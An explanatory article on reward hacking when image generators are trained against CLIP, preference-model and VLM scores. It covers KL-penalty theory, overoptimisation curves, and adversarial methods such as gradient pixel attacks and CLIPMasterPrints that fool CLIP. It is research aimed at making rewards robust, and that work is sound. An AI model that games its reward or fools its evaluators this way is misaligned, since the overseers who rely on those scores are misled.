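# How image generators exploit CLIP and vision-language model rewards

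## How image generators are trained against automatic scores

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written description, the prompt, into a picture. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, trained one on prompts that asked for a certain number of animals, while a second network scored how well each picture matched its prompt. The generator began to write the number, roughly spelled, in the picture instead of drawing that many animals, and the scoring network treated the writing as the correct count.

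An image generator is first trained on captioned pictures, which teaches it to imitate them. But users want pictures that look good and contain what the prompt describes, which imitation alone doesn't ensure. Steering a generator towards that by hand would require people to look at tens of thousands of samples, so developers instead train it further to raise a score produced by another network, called a reward model. This score is called a proxy reward because it stands in for human judgement. When the proxy reward rises while quality as people judge it falls, researchers call this reward hacking, or over-optimisation.

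### CLIP and CLIPScore

Many of the scores in use derive from CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*). CLIP consists of two networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector (a list of several hundred numbers), and a text encoder turns a text into a vector of the same length. Each training batch contained 32,768 pairs, so there were about a billion ways to match one image with one text, of which 32,768 were correct. Training adjusted both encoders until the vectors of correct pairs pointed in similar directions and the vectors of incorrect pairs did not.

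The measure of similar direction is cosine similarity. For a text vector $c$ and an image vector $v$,

$$\cos(c,v)=\frac{c\cdot v}{\|c\|\,\|v\|},$$

which equals 1 when the two point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Radford and colleagues first tried training a model to predict the exact words of each caption, but dropped this approach because the model learned too slowly. They instead trained CLIP to pick each image's caption out of a batch of 32,768, an easier task that probably demands less precision. CLIP has to extract whatever distinguishes the right caption from the others, which usually includes the subject and often the style, but need not include whether the picture shows six turtles or eight. Training also gave CLIP some ability to read text inside images.

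Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, turned the cosine into a score:

$$\text{CLIPScore}(c,v)=2.5\times\max(\cos(c,v),\,0).$$

In the CLIPScore paper, the observed cosines ran from roughly 0 to roughly 0.4, with none negative, so multiplying by 2.5 stretches the scores over the range from 0 to 1. A picture and a caption with a cosine of 0.3 get 0.75. CLIPScore was designed to grade captions for a given photograph, not pictures for a given prompt, and it grades captions well. In one test, each photograph came with its true caption and a copy with one wrong noun, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle", and CLIPScore gave the true caption the higher score in 87.2% of cases.

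That still leaves about one pair in eight wrong, even though the test involves a fairly coarse kind of mistake. The ceiling of 0.4 also applies only to ordinary images with ordinary captions. The formula itself goes up to 2.5, and a generator under training can produce pictures unlike any that Hessel and colleagues measured.

### Reward models fitted to human judgements

CLIPScore measures how well a picture matches a text, but not how good the picture is. The LAION aesthetic predictor, from the group that assembled the LAION collections of web images, estimates how much people will like a picture, with little extra computation. It ignores the prompt and computes a weighted sum of the numbers in CLIP's vector for the picture. *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) explains that the weights were fitted to people's answers to the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to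 10?" More elaborate networks predicted these ratings slightly better, but the team kept the simple model because they found its rankings of web images more attractive.

Other reward models learn from choices between pictures. These are preference rewards, and nearly all of them rest on the same assumption about how a score $s$ relates to a choice:

$$P(x_1 \text{ preferred to } x_2)=\frac{e^{s(x_1)}}{e^{s(x_1)}+e^{s(x_2)}}.$$

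Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between two pictures' scores, so a score is meaningful only when compared with another picture's score.

*Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected choices through a web app. A user typed a prompt, got two pictures, and picked one or declared a tie. After a pick, the app replaced the rejected picture with a new one. The team then trained CLIP further on these choices to produce PickScore, which, like CLIP, encodes the text and picture separately and uses the product of the two vectors as the score. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) built its scorer, HPS v2, in much the same way, but with hired annotators and with prompts from which ChatGPT had removed style words and artists' names. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023)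 started from BLIP, a different image-text network. Its scorer mixes text and picture features before a small network reduces them to one number, whereas CLIP compares two finished vectors.

More recent scorers replace CLIP and BLIP with a vision-language model (VLM), a language model that also takes images as input. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) did this in *HPSv3* because they considered the older encoders' features too poor, and because the older datasets lacked good photographs and images from current generators. Their network produces a mean and a spread for each score, which reduces the effect of image pairs on which annotators disagreed.

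| Scorer | Starting network | Human judgements behind it | Takes the prompt into account | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | CLIP (image encoder only) | Ratings from 1 to 10 | No | Schuhmann |
| ImageReward | BLIP | 136,892 comparisons by hired annotators | Yes | Xu and colleagues |
| PickScore | CLIP | 583,747 choices by users of a web app | Yes | Kirstain and colleagues |
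| HPS v2 | CLIP | 798,090 choices by hired annotators | Yes | Wu and colleagues |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL, a VLM | 1.17 million comparisons by annotators and Midjourney users | Yes | Ma and colleagues |

In published tests, these scorers predict people's choices about as well as other people do. On pairs from the web app, PickScore was 70.5% accurate and human experts were 68.0% accurate, a result Kirstain and colleagues call superhuman. But the experts were the researchers' friends and colleagues, and they did not know what the user had in mind when writing the prompt. HPS v2 agreed with annotators' choices 83.3% of the time on its own test set, while two annotators agreed with each other 78.1% of the time. Xu and colleagues found much less agreement among their annotators, 65.3%, and ImageReward's accuracy is about the same.

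These percentages depend heavily on how hard the pairs are to judge. In Wu and colleagues' data, annotators agreed on 93.1% of pairs comparing the weak generator GLIDE with Stable Diffusion 2.0, but on only 65.2% of pairs from two versions of Stable Diffusion. The aesthetic predictor ignores the prompt, yet it got 76.8% on the HPS v2 test set, well above plain CLIP's 65.1%, presumably because looks alone settle many comparisons between a good generator and a bad one. On the web-app pairs, which came from a handful of similar generators, it did no better than chance. During training, a reward model mostly compares pictures that one generator made for one prompt. Such pairs are hard to judge, so its accuracy on them is likely to be lower than the headline figure.

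### Scores from vision-language models

A VLM's answers can also provide a score, without any fitting to human choices. Black and colleagues showed each generated picture to LLaVA, a VLM, asked it "what is happening in this image?" and compared its caption with the prompt. They used BERTScore, which measures how close two texts are in meaning, in the version that checks how much of the prompt appears in the caption. The score falls when the caption leaves out details from the prompt, but extra things in the picture mostly do not lower it. The generator in the opening example was training against this score.

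A caption may leave out the very detail that matters, so another method puts the question directly: does this picture show six turtles? A VLM produces its answer by assigning a probability to every possible next word, and the score is the share that goes to "yes":

$$\text{score}=\frac{p_{\text{yes}}}{p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}}}.$$

This gives a graded number, whereas the written answer would give only "yes" or "no". Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, reverse the formula by asking whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts (visible defects such as a duplicated limb) and taking the probability of "no". Long prompts need many questions. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, had a language model break 10,000 prompts into 182,000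 yes-or-no questions, about 18 per prompt, and used the fraction answered "yes" as the score.

Some faults are hard to judge from one picture, such as whether a cartoon looks too photographic. For these, Ban and colleagues show the VLM two pictures and ask which shows more of the fault. One picture comes from the generator in training and the other from the reference model, a frozen copy of the generator from before this training began. Because a VLM's choice can depend on which picture comes first, they run every pair in both orders. The drawback is that this comparison does not give each picture its own score.

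### How training uses the score

Most current generators make a picture by removing noise. A diffusion generator learns from pictures to which its makers have added random noise in stages, until nothing else is left, and it learns to undo the noising a step at a time. To make a new picture it starts from pure noise and works backwards, typically over some 50 steps, with the prompt guiding each one. Flow-matching generators, which Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, describe as the dominant design, simplify the route. They treat each noisy picture as a point on a straight line between a real picture $x_0$ and noise $x_1$,

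$$x_t=(1-t)\,x_0+t\,x_1,$$

and learn to predict the direction of the line, $x_1-x_0$. Following the predictions back from noise leads to a picture, and chance plays no part after the starting noise. A smaller family, the autoregressive generators, builds a picture piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence.

Policy-gradient training needs nothing from the reward model except the score of each finished picture. The generator makes a batch of pictures, the reward model scores them, and the update makes the steps that led to high scores more probable. For a diffusion generator with weights $\theta$ and a prompt $c$, Black and colleagues write the direction of the update as

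$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)\; r(x_0,c)\right],$$

where $p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c)$ is the probability of one denoising step and $r(x_0,c)$ the score of the final picture. Every step on the way to a picture gets credit in proportion to that one score. The reward model can be anything that returns a number, and Black and colleagues trained generators on the size of a picture's compressed file as readily as on its aesthetic score.

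The method requires some randomness in the steps, because a generator that always takes the same route offers no alternatives to reinforce. Flow-matching generators lack this randomness, so Liu and colleagues add noise at every step, with a correction that keeps the overall distribution of pictures at each stage unchanged. They also found that 10 rough steps per picture were enough during training, although their generator normally takes 40.

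Their update rule, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), comes from work on language models. For each prompt the generator makes a group of $G$ pictures, with scores $R_1,\dots,R_G$. Each picture then gets an advantage, the number that replaces the raw score in the update:

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

Suppose four pictures score 0.27, 0.28, 0.29 and 0.30. The mean is 0.285, the standard deviation is about 0.011, and the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If the scores were ten times further apart, the advantages would be the same. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps training steady across easy and hard prompts, but it also lets a score difference too small to see in the pictures affect the generator's training as much as an obvious one. Liu and colleagues limit the size of each update and add a KL penalty, which grows as the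 generator's output distribution moves away from the reference model's.

DiffusionNFT, the method Ban and colleagues use, adds fresh noise to finished pictures and trains the generator's predictions towards the high-scoring ones and away from the low-scoring ones. It does not use the probabilities of individual denoising steps.

Reward-gradient training uses the reward model's derivatives as well as its score. Because a reward model is a neural network, one can compute how its score would change with each pixel of the picture and use that to update the generator's weights. Xu and colleagues' method, ReFL, runs the denoising normally up to a randomly chosen late step, has the generator predict the finished picture directly from there, scores the prediction with ImageReward, and sends the derivatives back through that last prediction. They use only late steps because ImageReward's scores did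 not reliably separate good samples from bad ones until after about step 30 of 40. They also mix in the ordinary training loss on captioned pictures to keep the generator from overfitting quickly.

A policy-gradient update uses only one number per picture, while a reward-gradient update in effect uses information about how to change every pixel to raise the score, whether or not the change improves the picture. Hong and colleagues mention an earlier team's hypothesis that this makes reward-gradient methods more prone to reward hacking. The hypothesis is plausible, but policy-gradient training is clearly vulnerable too, as the miscounted animals show.

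### What counts as reward hacking

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a formal definition. Let $R$ be the true reward, $\tilde R$ the proxy reward, and $J(\pi,R)$ the average true reward that a policy $\pi$ earns. A policy here is simply a generator, seen as a rule for producing pictures from prompts. The definition requires that $\tilde R$ correlate positively with $R$ on the output of the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy optimised for $\tilde R$ ends up with

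$$J(\pi,R)<J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R).$$

A generator has therefore hacked the reward if it maximises the proxy but is worse than the reference model on the true objective. The correlation requirement excludes cases where the score was never a proxy for beauty, such as deliberately training a generator to make ugly pictures. The comparison with the reference model sets a threshold, so that a merely mediocre result does not count. One example given for this definition comes from a traffic simulator, where average speed is a sensible proxy for short journeys as long as cars drive the way people do. A policy that maximised average speed had its cars block the on-ramps, which sped up traffic on the highway, but the cars behind the blockade never arrived.

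The true reward for pictures is what people think of them, so the strict definition requires people to compare the trained generator's pictures with the reference model's. Many studies instead use a held-out scorer, a reward model not used in training. This is cheaper and often informative, but a held-out scorer is also a proxy. In an experiment on language models, Laidlaw and colleagues treated a larger reward model as the true reward and found that it could also be hacked with enough optimisation.

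Researchers on image generators mostly use the term "reward hacking" more loosely. Liu and colleagues, for example, use it whenever the reward rises while image quality or diversity falls. If a generator's images improve for a thousand updates and then deteriorate, but remain better than the reference model's, the generator has hacked its reward in the loose sense but not under the strict definition.

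One reason scores can differ from human judgement is the taste of the raters. Black and colleagues note that the highest-rated images used to train the aesthetic predictor are mostly artworks. Even if a scorer reproduces this taste perfectly, training on it will pull a generator towards art when the user wanted a snapshot. Wu and colleagues concede that HPS v2 may carry the biases of its 57 annotators. A more accurate scorer would not help, because it would copy the same people more closely, but using different raters might.

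Another reason is that the scorer makes mistakes, giving the higher score to a picture that its own raters would have rejected. Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs in which people had marked one picture as sound and the other as containing artifacts. HPS gave the sound picture the higher score in 108 pairs, barely better than chance, and the aesthetic predictor did so in only 84, which is worse than chance. The sample is small and hand-picked, and a picture with a defect may have other merits, so some of these reversals may not be mistakes. Still, it seems unlikely that raters would choose the defective picture half the time. Ban and colleagues suggest a likely cause of such errors: a preference reward learns little about properties that rarely decide people's votes.

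A scorer may also be accurate but have a narrow purpose. *Cosmos 3* (2026), a report on a family of generative models, gives the aesthetic score alongside HPSv3 because the aesthetic score does not depend on the prompt and so cannot measure whether a picture follows it. An object counter can count the giraffes correctly in every picture but cannot measure whether any of the pictures is pleasant to look at. Better raters or a better fit would not remove these limitations, so the natural response is to add a second score.

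It can be difficult to tell from a single picture whether a scorer has reproduced a user's taste or made an error. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that PickScore often favours prettier pictures than CLIP does, sometimes even when they follow the prompt less closely. Whether that is an error depends on whether the user who wrote the prompt picked the prettier picture or the more faithful one.

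## Why maximising an imperfect score can make images worse

A reward model that gets one pair in five wrong is still useful for choosing between two finished pictures. Training, however, uses the model's scores to update the generator hundreds or thousands of times, and each update makes the generator more likely to produce pictures that the model overrates. An exploit, meaning a kind of picture that scores higher than it deserves, can therefore become common even if the generator almost never produced it at first. How rare an exploit can be at first and still become common depends on the KL penalty, and can be calculated exactly for an idealised version of training.

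### The optimum of training with a KL penalty

Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)$ be the probability that the reference model produces picture $x$ for some prompt, and $\tilde R(x)$ the picture's proxy reward. Training with a KL penalty looks for the distribution $p$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[\tilde R(x)]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\left[\log\frac{p(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right],$$

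where $\beta$ is the price of departing from the reference model. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, give the known solution:

$$p^*(x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\;e^{\tilde R(x)/\beta}}{Z}.$$

$Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To prove that $p^*$ is the best choice, we can rewrite the objective in terms of it as $\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,p^*)$. The first term does not depend on $p$. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the objective is highest at $p=p^*$. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, call this an exponential tilt. It multiplies each picture's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score.

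Nobody can compute $Z$ for a real generator, but it cancels when one compares two pictures, $x$ and $y$:

$$\frac{p^*(x)}{p^*(y)}=e^{(\tilde R(x)-\tilde R(y))/\beta}\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

Suppose the prompt asks for six turtles. The reference model draws six turtles 10,000 times for every time it draws one turtle with a large "6" beside it, but this exploit scores 0.2 higher than the correct picture. With $\beta=0.02$, the exponent is 10 and the factor is about 22,000, so after training the exploit is 2.2 times as common as the correct picture. With $\beta=0.05$, the exponent is 4 and the factor is about 55, so the exploit is still only about 0.5% as common as the correct picture, and most users would never see it.

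An exploit becomes more likely than the honest picture when its lead in score exceeds $\beta$ times the natural logarithm of how many times rarer it originally was. An exploit that was 10,000 times rarer needs a lead of more than 0.18 at $\beta=0.02$ and 0.46 at $\beta=0.05$. Rarity is weak protection because the required lead grows only logarithmically. An exploit that was a million times rarer needs a lead only 1.5 times as large.

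Without any penalty, the optimal generator produces only the highest-scoring picture for each prompt, however rare that picture was before training. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) proves that this collapse is unavoidable when training maximises the expected reward without restriction. The paper uses "reward hacking" to mean that the generator produces only a small set of pictures, and concludes that this is not caused by flaws in the reward. With a perfect score, the collapse would still leave one excellent picture per prompt, so the pictures themselves get worse only if the score is wrong somewhere.

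The penalty also treats exploits and rare good pictures alike. If the numeral in the example were instead an unusual composition that people prefer, $\beta=0.05$ would still hold it to 0.5%. In the GARDO paper, He and colleagues trained a small network on a toy problem with several separate clusters of high reward. With a large $\beta$, policy-gradient training failed to raise the reward, and with a small one the network collapsed and missed most of the clusters. GARDO therefore applies the penalty only to pictures whose scores are suspiciously high compared with those from other reward models.

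Real training departs from the formula in a few ways. The formula describes the end of a perfect optimisation, and most runs stop well before that. The effect of $\beta$ also depends on the scale of the score, because multiplying every score by ten is the same as dividing $\beta$ by ten. A value that is safe with one reward model may be far too small with another, or with the same one once the training method has rescaled its scores. (*Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) points out that CLIP and HPS scores barely vary among pictures for one prompt, which makes this rescaling especially strong.)

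The penalty is usually an approximation too. A flow-matching generator gives no usable probability for a finished picture, so developers penalise the squared difference between the directions that the trained generator and the reference model predict during denoising. Passaro and colleagues explain that, with the right weights, this equals the KL divergence between the two models' whole denoising routes, which is an upper bound on the divergence between their finished pictures. The generator can therefore be penalised for reaching the same pictures by a different route.

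### Where the scorer's errors lie

The simplest assumption about a scorer's errors is that they are random noise. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work this case out. Let the score be the true reward $X$ plus independent noise $N$, both normally distributed with mean zero. Among outputs with score $s$, the average true reward is then

$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid X+N=s]=s\cdot\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(N)}.$$

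If the noise varies as much as the true reward, half of every gain in score is a gain in true reward. The score overstates the improvement, but optimising it keeps raising the true reward, so noise of this kind can't explain why images get worse.

Maximising an imperfect score can make images worse when the score's errors grow as the generator moves away from ordinary pictures. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model for written answers whose training data contained only cases where longer answers were better. The model learns to reward length, even for answers far longer than any in the data, where extra length no longer helps. An image scorer could make the same error with colour. If raters mostly chose the more vivid of two ordinary pictures, their choices would not show at what point vivid colour becomes garish.

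Human comparisons constrain the scorer's output only for images like those the raters saw. Scores for other images may be too high or too low, and maximisation steers the generator towards images whose scores are too high. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes the same process in language and multimodal models, where strong optimisation produces outputs that are poorly represented in the evaluator's training data, and superficial signs of quality dominate their scores.

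A KL penalty only partly addresses this, because it keeps the generator close to the reference model, whose pictures can be quite different from those the scorer was trained on. PickScore, for example, was trained on pictures from a few generators from 2023 or earlier, so a current generator may already make pictures unlike them before any training against PickScore begins.

A scorer can also fail by missing some features of a picture. *ReDiF* (2025) trains a fast generator to imitate a slower one, using a score that compares their pictures through image encoders. A change to a picture affects the score only if it changes the encoders' vectors. Once the fast generator matches the slow one in everything the encoders capture, further training can alter the rest of the picture without lowering the score.

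### The rise and fall of true quality

If the score is roughly right near the reference model and increasingly wrong further away, true quality should rise and then fall during training. Gao and colleagues measured this on language models. Asking people to judge outputs at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its score the gold reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. They then optimised answers against a proxy, using either policy-gradient training or best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

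They measured the distance from the starting model as $d=\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$, and found that simple curves described the change in gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{policy gradient}}(d)=d\,(a-b\log d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the methods and between reward models. In the best-of-$n$ curve, the gold reward peaks at $d=a/2b$, and the entire gain is gone at twice that distance. The policy-gradient curve falls more gently, reaching zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance. The team chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it still fit when they extended the data to $n=60{,}000$.

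Larger proxy reward models had a smaller $b$, and training them on more comparisons also helped. Making the language model larger barely moved the peak. A KL penalty didn't improve the gold reward available at a given distance, so it worked much like stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings. A more basic limitation is that the gold reward was itself a network's output, so the experiment measured how far a proxy departs from its labels but not whether those labels match what people want.

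More data should push the peak further out, but perhaps not by much. In a theoretical model by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, possible answers have independent, normally distributed rewards and the trainer learns about them only through $M$ comparisons. The achievable gain then grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}},$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence that training may use up. Beyond $K\approx\log M$, moving further brings no more real improvement and risks over-optimisation. The formula fitted their experiments well, with a 70-billion-parameter language model as the gold reward and up to 300,000 comparisons. Constants aside, going from 300,000 comparisons to 3 million would extend the useful distance by about 18% and the gain by about 9%.

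Ban and colleagues provide the clearest case of the same pattern in images. They trained the generator FLUX.2-dev against a single preference reward, once with PickScore and once with their own reward model, fitted to about 5 million votes. In both runs the proxy reward kept climbing while quality soon levelled off and then dropped. They measured quality by how often a VLM, Gemini 3.5 Flash, preferred the trained generator's picture to the reference model's on 1,000 prompts. With their own reward model, the best checkpoint won 50.7% of comparisons, essentially a tie. With PickScore, the generator was already behind at the first checkpoint they tested, and its best result was 46.1%. Both generators followed the prompt less closely as training went on, although the pictures stayed about as attractive with the team's own reward. Ban and colleagues suggest that a single score lets gains in beauty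 make up for missing content.

This result loosely fits a rise and fall, but it doesn't establish Gao and colleagues' law, because Ban and colleagues plotted quality against training time instead of KL distance, ran each experiment once, and used a VLM as the judge. When GPT-5.4 was the judge, the order of the two rewards reversed, with 41.7% for the team's own reward and 51.7% for PickScore. The result on a second generator, Ideogram 4, is less ambiguous. Both judges preferred the reference model by a wide margin whichever preference reward the team used, even with an added reward for legible text.

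Ban and colleagues also varied the number of votes used to build their reward model, in runs that combined it with checklist rewards. The win rate rose from 53.7% with 10,000 votes to 60.7% with 100,000, 61.1% with 500,000 and 64.2% with the full set. This slow growth is consistent with a logarithmic relationship, but four runs are too few to establish one.

### Whether access to derivatives makes exploits likelier

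The formula for $p^*$ contains the score, the reference model and $\beta$, but not the training method. If those three are the same, policy-gradient and reward-gradient training will reach the same distribution given enough time, with the same exploits in it. They can differ only in how quickly they reach it and which distributions they produce along the way.

There is good reason to expect reward-gradient training to exploit a scorer more quickly than policy-gradient training does. A 512 by 512 pixel picture consists of about 786,000 numbers. Following the scorer's derivatives raises the score roughly 890 times (the square root of 786,000) as much as a typical random change of the same small size. Adversarial images are made this way, by combining many tiny alterations that greatly change a network's output while the content looks the same. Policy-gradient training can only reinforce pictures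 the generator has produced, so it cannot reinforce a pixel pattern that never appears in a sample. The difference is smaller in practice, because reward-gradient training changes the generator's weights and not the pixels directly, and the weights limit which patterns it can make.

Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, looked for signs of this during training. They define sharpness as the largest drop in score that a small change to an image can cause, averaged over images. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 against HPS v2 with DRaFT, a reward-gradient method that backpropagates the score's gradient through the denoising steps. As sharpness rose, scores from two held-out scorers fell, with correlations of −0.80 for PickScore and −0.67 for ImageReward. This is consistent with the generator drifting towards adversarial images. But any two quantities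 that trend in opposite directions during a run will be negatively correlated, and this test had no policy-gradient run for comparison.

In *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues (2024) compared their policy-gradient method with two reward-gradient methods, ReFL and DRaFT. They suggested that direct access to the scorer's derivatives makes reward hacking more likely. They trained Stable Diffusion 2 against ImageReward on 1.5 million prompts. On prompts from the same source, ReFL scored highest at 1.29, against 0.85 for the policy-gradient method and 0.82 for DRaFT. When people compared pictures for 400 prompts, the policy-gradient generator came first, DRaFT third and ReFL fourth. Both reward-gradient methods often produced overdetailed pictures with fine-grained noise.

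ReFL may have ranked low only because it optimised the score harder. DRaFT is a more informative comparison because people liked its pictures less than the policy-gradient generator's even though the two had almost the same score. Matching on the score is also fairer than matching on KL distance, because Gao and colleagues found that policy-gradient training uses far more KL than best-of-$n$ sampling for a similar effect. However, the second-placed method trains on the reference model's own pictures, weighted by score, and it reached a score of only 0.44. Some of the ranking may therefore come from optimising the score less, rather than from not using its derivatives. The team that ran the comparison also designed the winning method.

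Policy-gradient training also finds exploits, as when a generator drew written numbers instead of animals, and Ban and colleagues' generators declined without using the reward's derivatives. *Diffusion Alignment as Variational Expectation-Maximization* (2025) compares methods trained on the LAION aesthetic score, and for both DRaFT and Black and colleagues' policy-gradient method it shows pictures from the last checkpoint before significant collapse. Noise can also appear without derivatives. He and colleagues show noisy pictures with blurred backgrounds from a policy-gradient run that rewarded legible text. The evidence supports a difference in speed, and probably in how often fine pixel noise appears, but it doesn't show that withholding the derivatives makes a score safe to maximise.

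### Which exploit appears, and when

Predicting an exploit from the formula requires knowing which images the scorer overrates and how probable each is under the reference model. Developers don't have this information, and would use it to repair the scorer if they did. They rely instead on patterns seen in training runs that went wrong. According to *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026), preference rewards often lead to recurring styles, colours and templates, while rewards for checkable properties, such as the presence of the right objects, tend to strip out backgrounds and can do so very early in training.

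*The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) tracks the average brightness, saturation, contrast, colourfulness and whiteness of a generator's pictures, because reward hacking can push any of them to extremes. The theory doesn't predict which one will change. None of the five measures would be likely to reveal a small numeral written next to a turtle.

Choosing when to stop training is no easier. Gao and colleagues could locate the peak because they measured a gold reward at every distance, and they fitted the constants in their curves to those measurements. The proxy reward alone does not show when the peak has passed. In *ReDiF* it kept rising or stayed at its maximum after the pictures had stopped improving, and when training continued past the planned end, the pictures developed structured artifacts that the score did not penalise. *ReDiF* therefore set the length of training using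 FID, a statistical comparison between two sets of pictures, on held-out data. Ban and colleagues saved five checkpoints per run and used a VLM to compare each with the reference model.

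## Adversarial images and written words that mislead CLIP-type encoders

Researchers can look for errors in an encoder's scores without training a generator. They keep the encoder fixed and change a picture until its score for some text rises. If the picture scores well without showing what the text describes, they have found an error that a generator might also learn to exploit.

### Pixel attacks and CLIP-guided search

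The simplest attack takes a single step. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *FuseDream*, took a photograph $x$ and a text $c$, and looked for a small change $\delta$ that raises the cosine $s$ between them:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\; s(c,\,x+\delta).$$

The attack used the fast gradient sign method, which computes how the score responds to each pixel and then changes every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that raises the score. The new picture looked almost identical to the original photograph but scored much higher. *Pixels still beat text*, a post on attacks against CLIP, describes a version that repeats this step. It reports that this version generally made it very easy to switch CLIP's answer from one class to another on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs.

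One might try to avoid such pictures by searching only among the outputs of an image generator. This was a popular way to make pictures from text in 2021. It used a GAN, an older kind of generator that turns a list of numbers, the latent code $\xi$, into a picture in one pass. Without any further training, an optimiser adjusted $\xi$ to maximise $s(c,g(\xi))$, where $g$ is the fixed generator.

Liu, Gong and colleagues tried this with BigGAN, a generator trained on photographs of 1,000 kinds of object. They started from a code that produced a dog and optimised it to match "A photo of a cat". The CLIP score rose, but the picture remained a dog with slightly different colours. The result was an adversarial image close to the starting point, even though BigGAN generated every candidate.

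Their remedy, AugCLIP, scores many randomly altered copies of the picture and takes the average:

$$s_{\text{Aug}}(c,x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[s(c,x')\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is a random process that shifts the colours, moves or resizes the picture, and cuts out patches. A change to the picture is now worth making only if it raises the score on most of the altered copies.

Suppose the gradient for each altered copy is the sum of a part that all copies share and a part that varies independently between them. Averaging over $n$ copies leaves the shared part unchanged and shrinks the varying part by a factor of $\sqrt n$, so with 50 copies the varying part falls to about a seventh of its size. A pixel pattern that works only at one exact position and in one exact colour contributes mostly to the varying part. Whiskers and pointed ears remain after a small shift, so they contribute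 to the shared part. The alterations also do little harm to the score's meaning, because CLIP's training images varied in colour, position and view.

When the same search maximised AugCLIP instead, it soon turned the dog into a white cat. This raised the plain CLIP score about as much as optimising it directly had, whereas maximising the plain score raised AugCLIP only a little. Images of cats with equally high plain scores therefore existed, and the first search stopped at the dog because a fragile solution was closer to its starting point.

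The FuseDream paper also compares several methods on 30,000 captions from MS COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. The team tested whether a network could pick the right caption for each picture out of 100, once with CLIP and once with an older retrieval network, which some earlier generators had used in training.

| Pictures | Scorer the method optimised | Right caption picked by CLIP | Right caption picked by the older network |
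|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | None | 82.8% | 68.6% |
| BigSleep | CLIP | 91.9% | 28.8% |
| FuseDream | AugCLIP | 98.5% | 66.1% |
| DM-GAN | The older network | 65.5% | 91.9% |

Every method beat real photographs on the scorer it had optimised and fell below them on the other. If the generated pictures really matched their captions better than photographs do, both networks should score them higher. BigSleep, which adjusts BigGAN's codes to maximise the CLIP score, has the widest gap. FuseDream comes close to real photographs on the older network, which suggests that averaging removed much of the problem, although its other changes, such as choosing the best starting points from 10,000 random codes, may account for some of the improvement.

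### One picture that matches many captions

Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, looked for a single picture that would outscore the right picture for many texts at once. For captions $c_1,\dots,c_n$ they maximised the lowest of the scores,

$$\max_x\;\min_k\; s(c_k,x),$$

so that a picture could not succeed by matching a few captions very well and the rest badly.

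They searched in three ways. The first search started from random noise and followed the gradient for 1,000 steps. The second also followed the gradient, but it started from a real picture and could change each colour value by at most 15 levels out of 255. The third used an evolutionary algorithm instead of the gradient. This algorithm proposes a batch of candidates, keeps the statistics of the better ones and uses them to propose the next batch. The candidates were latent codes for the decoder of Stable Diffusion, which turns the generator's compressed internal picture into pixels.

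In the first test, the targets were the titles and artists of ten famous paintings, such as the "Mona Lisa" and "Guernica". The real paintings had cosine similarities of 0.27 to 0.33 with their own titles. In the second test, the targets were 25 object classes from ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The team counted how many photographs of those classes scored lower than the fooling picture on their own labels.

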